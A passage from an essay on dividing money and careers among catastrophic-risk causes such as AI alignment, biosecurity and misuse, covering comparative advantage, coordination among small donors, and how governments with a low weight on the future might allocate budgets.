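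The same reasoning applies to careers, after adjusting for skill. Suppose an hour of skilled work on alignment prevents three times as much harm as an hour on biosecurity. A student who would be equally good at either should then choose alignment, but a virologist who is five times as productive in biosecurity as in alignment should stay in biosecurity.

Specialising causes trouble when many small donors act at once. If a thousand people with 0.01 units each read that misuse is the better place to start, and all give on the same day, misuse gets all 10 units instead of the 1.6 it should have had. They can avoid this by giving at different times and first checking what has changed, or by giving through a fund whose managers see the total.

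A government is in a different position because it is large enough to use up the best opportunities in any one field. Its budget can make up most of the 10 units, so it has to work out the overall split. Some of its tools also stop producing gains quickly. Passing a DNA-screening law, for example, is a one-time gain.

Governments also act for people who disagree about *K*. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that a democracy can't base its policy on the enormous value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports spending much more on catastrophes. A government that follows this advice will use a fairly low *K*, and the worked example suggests that it will spend a substantial share of its budget on misuse. Private donors who give more weight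 to future people can then fund the permanent risks that the government has left underfunded.
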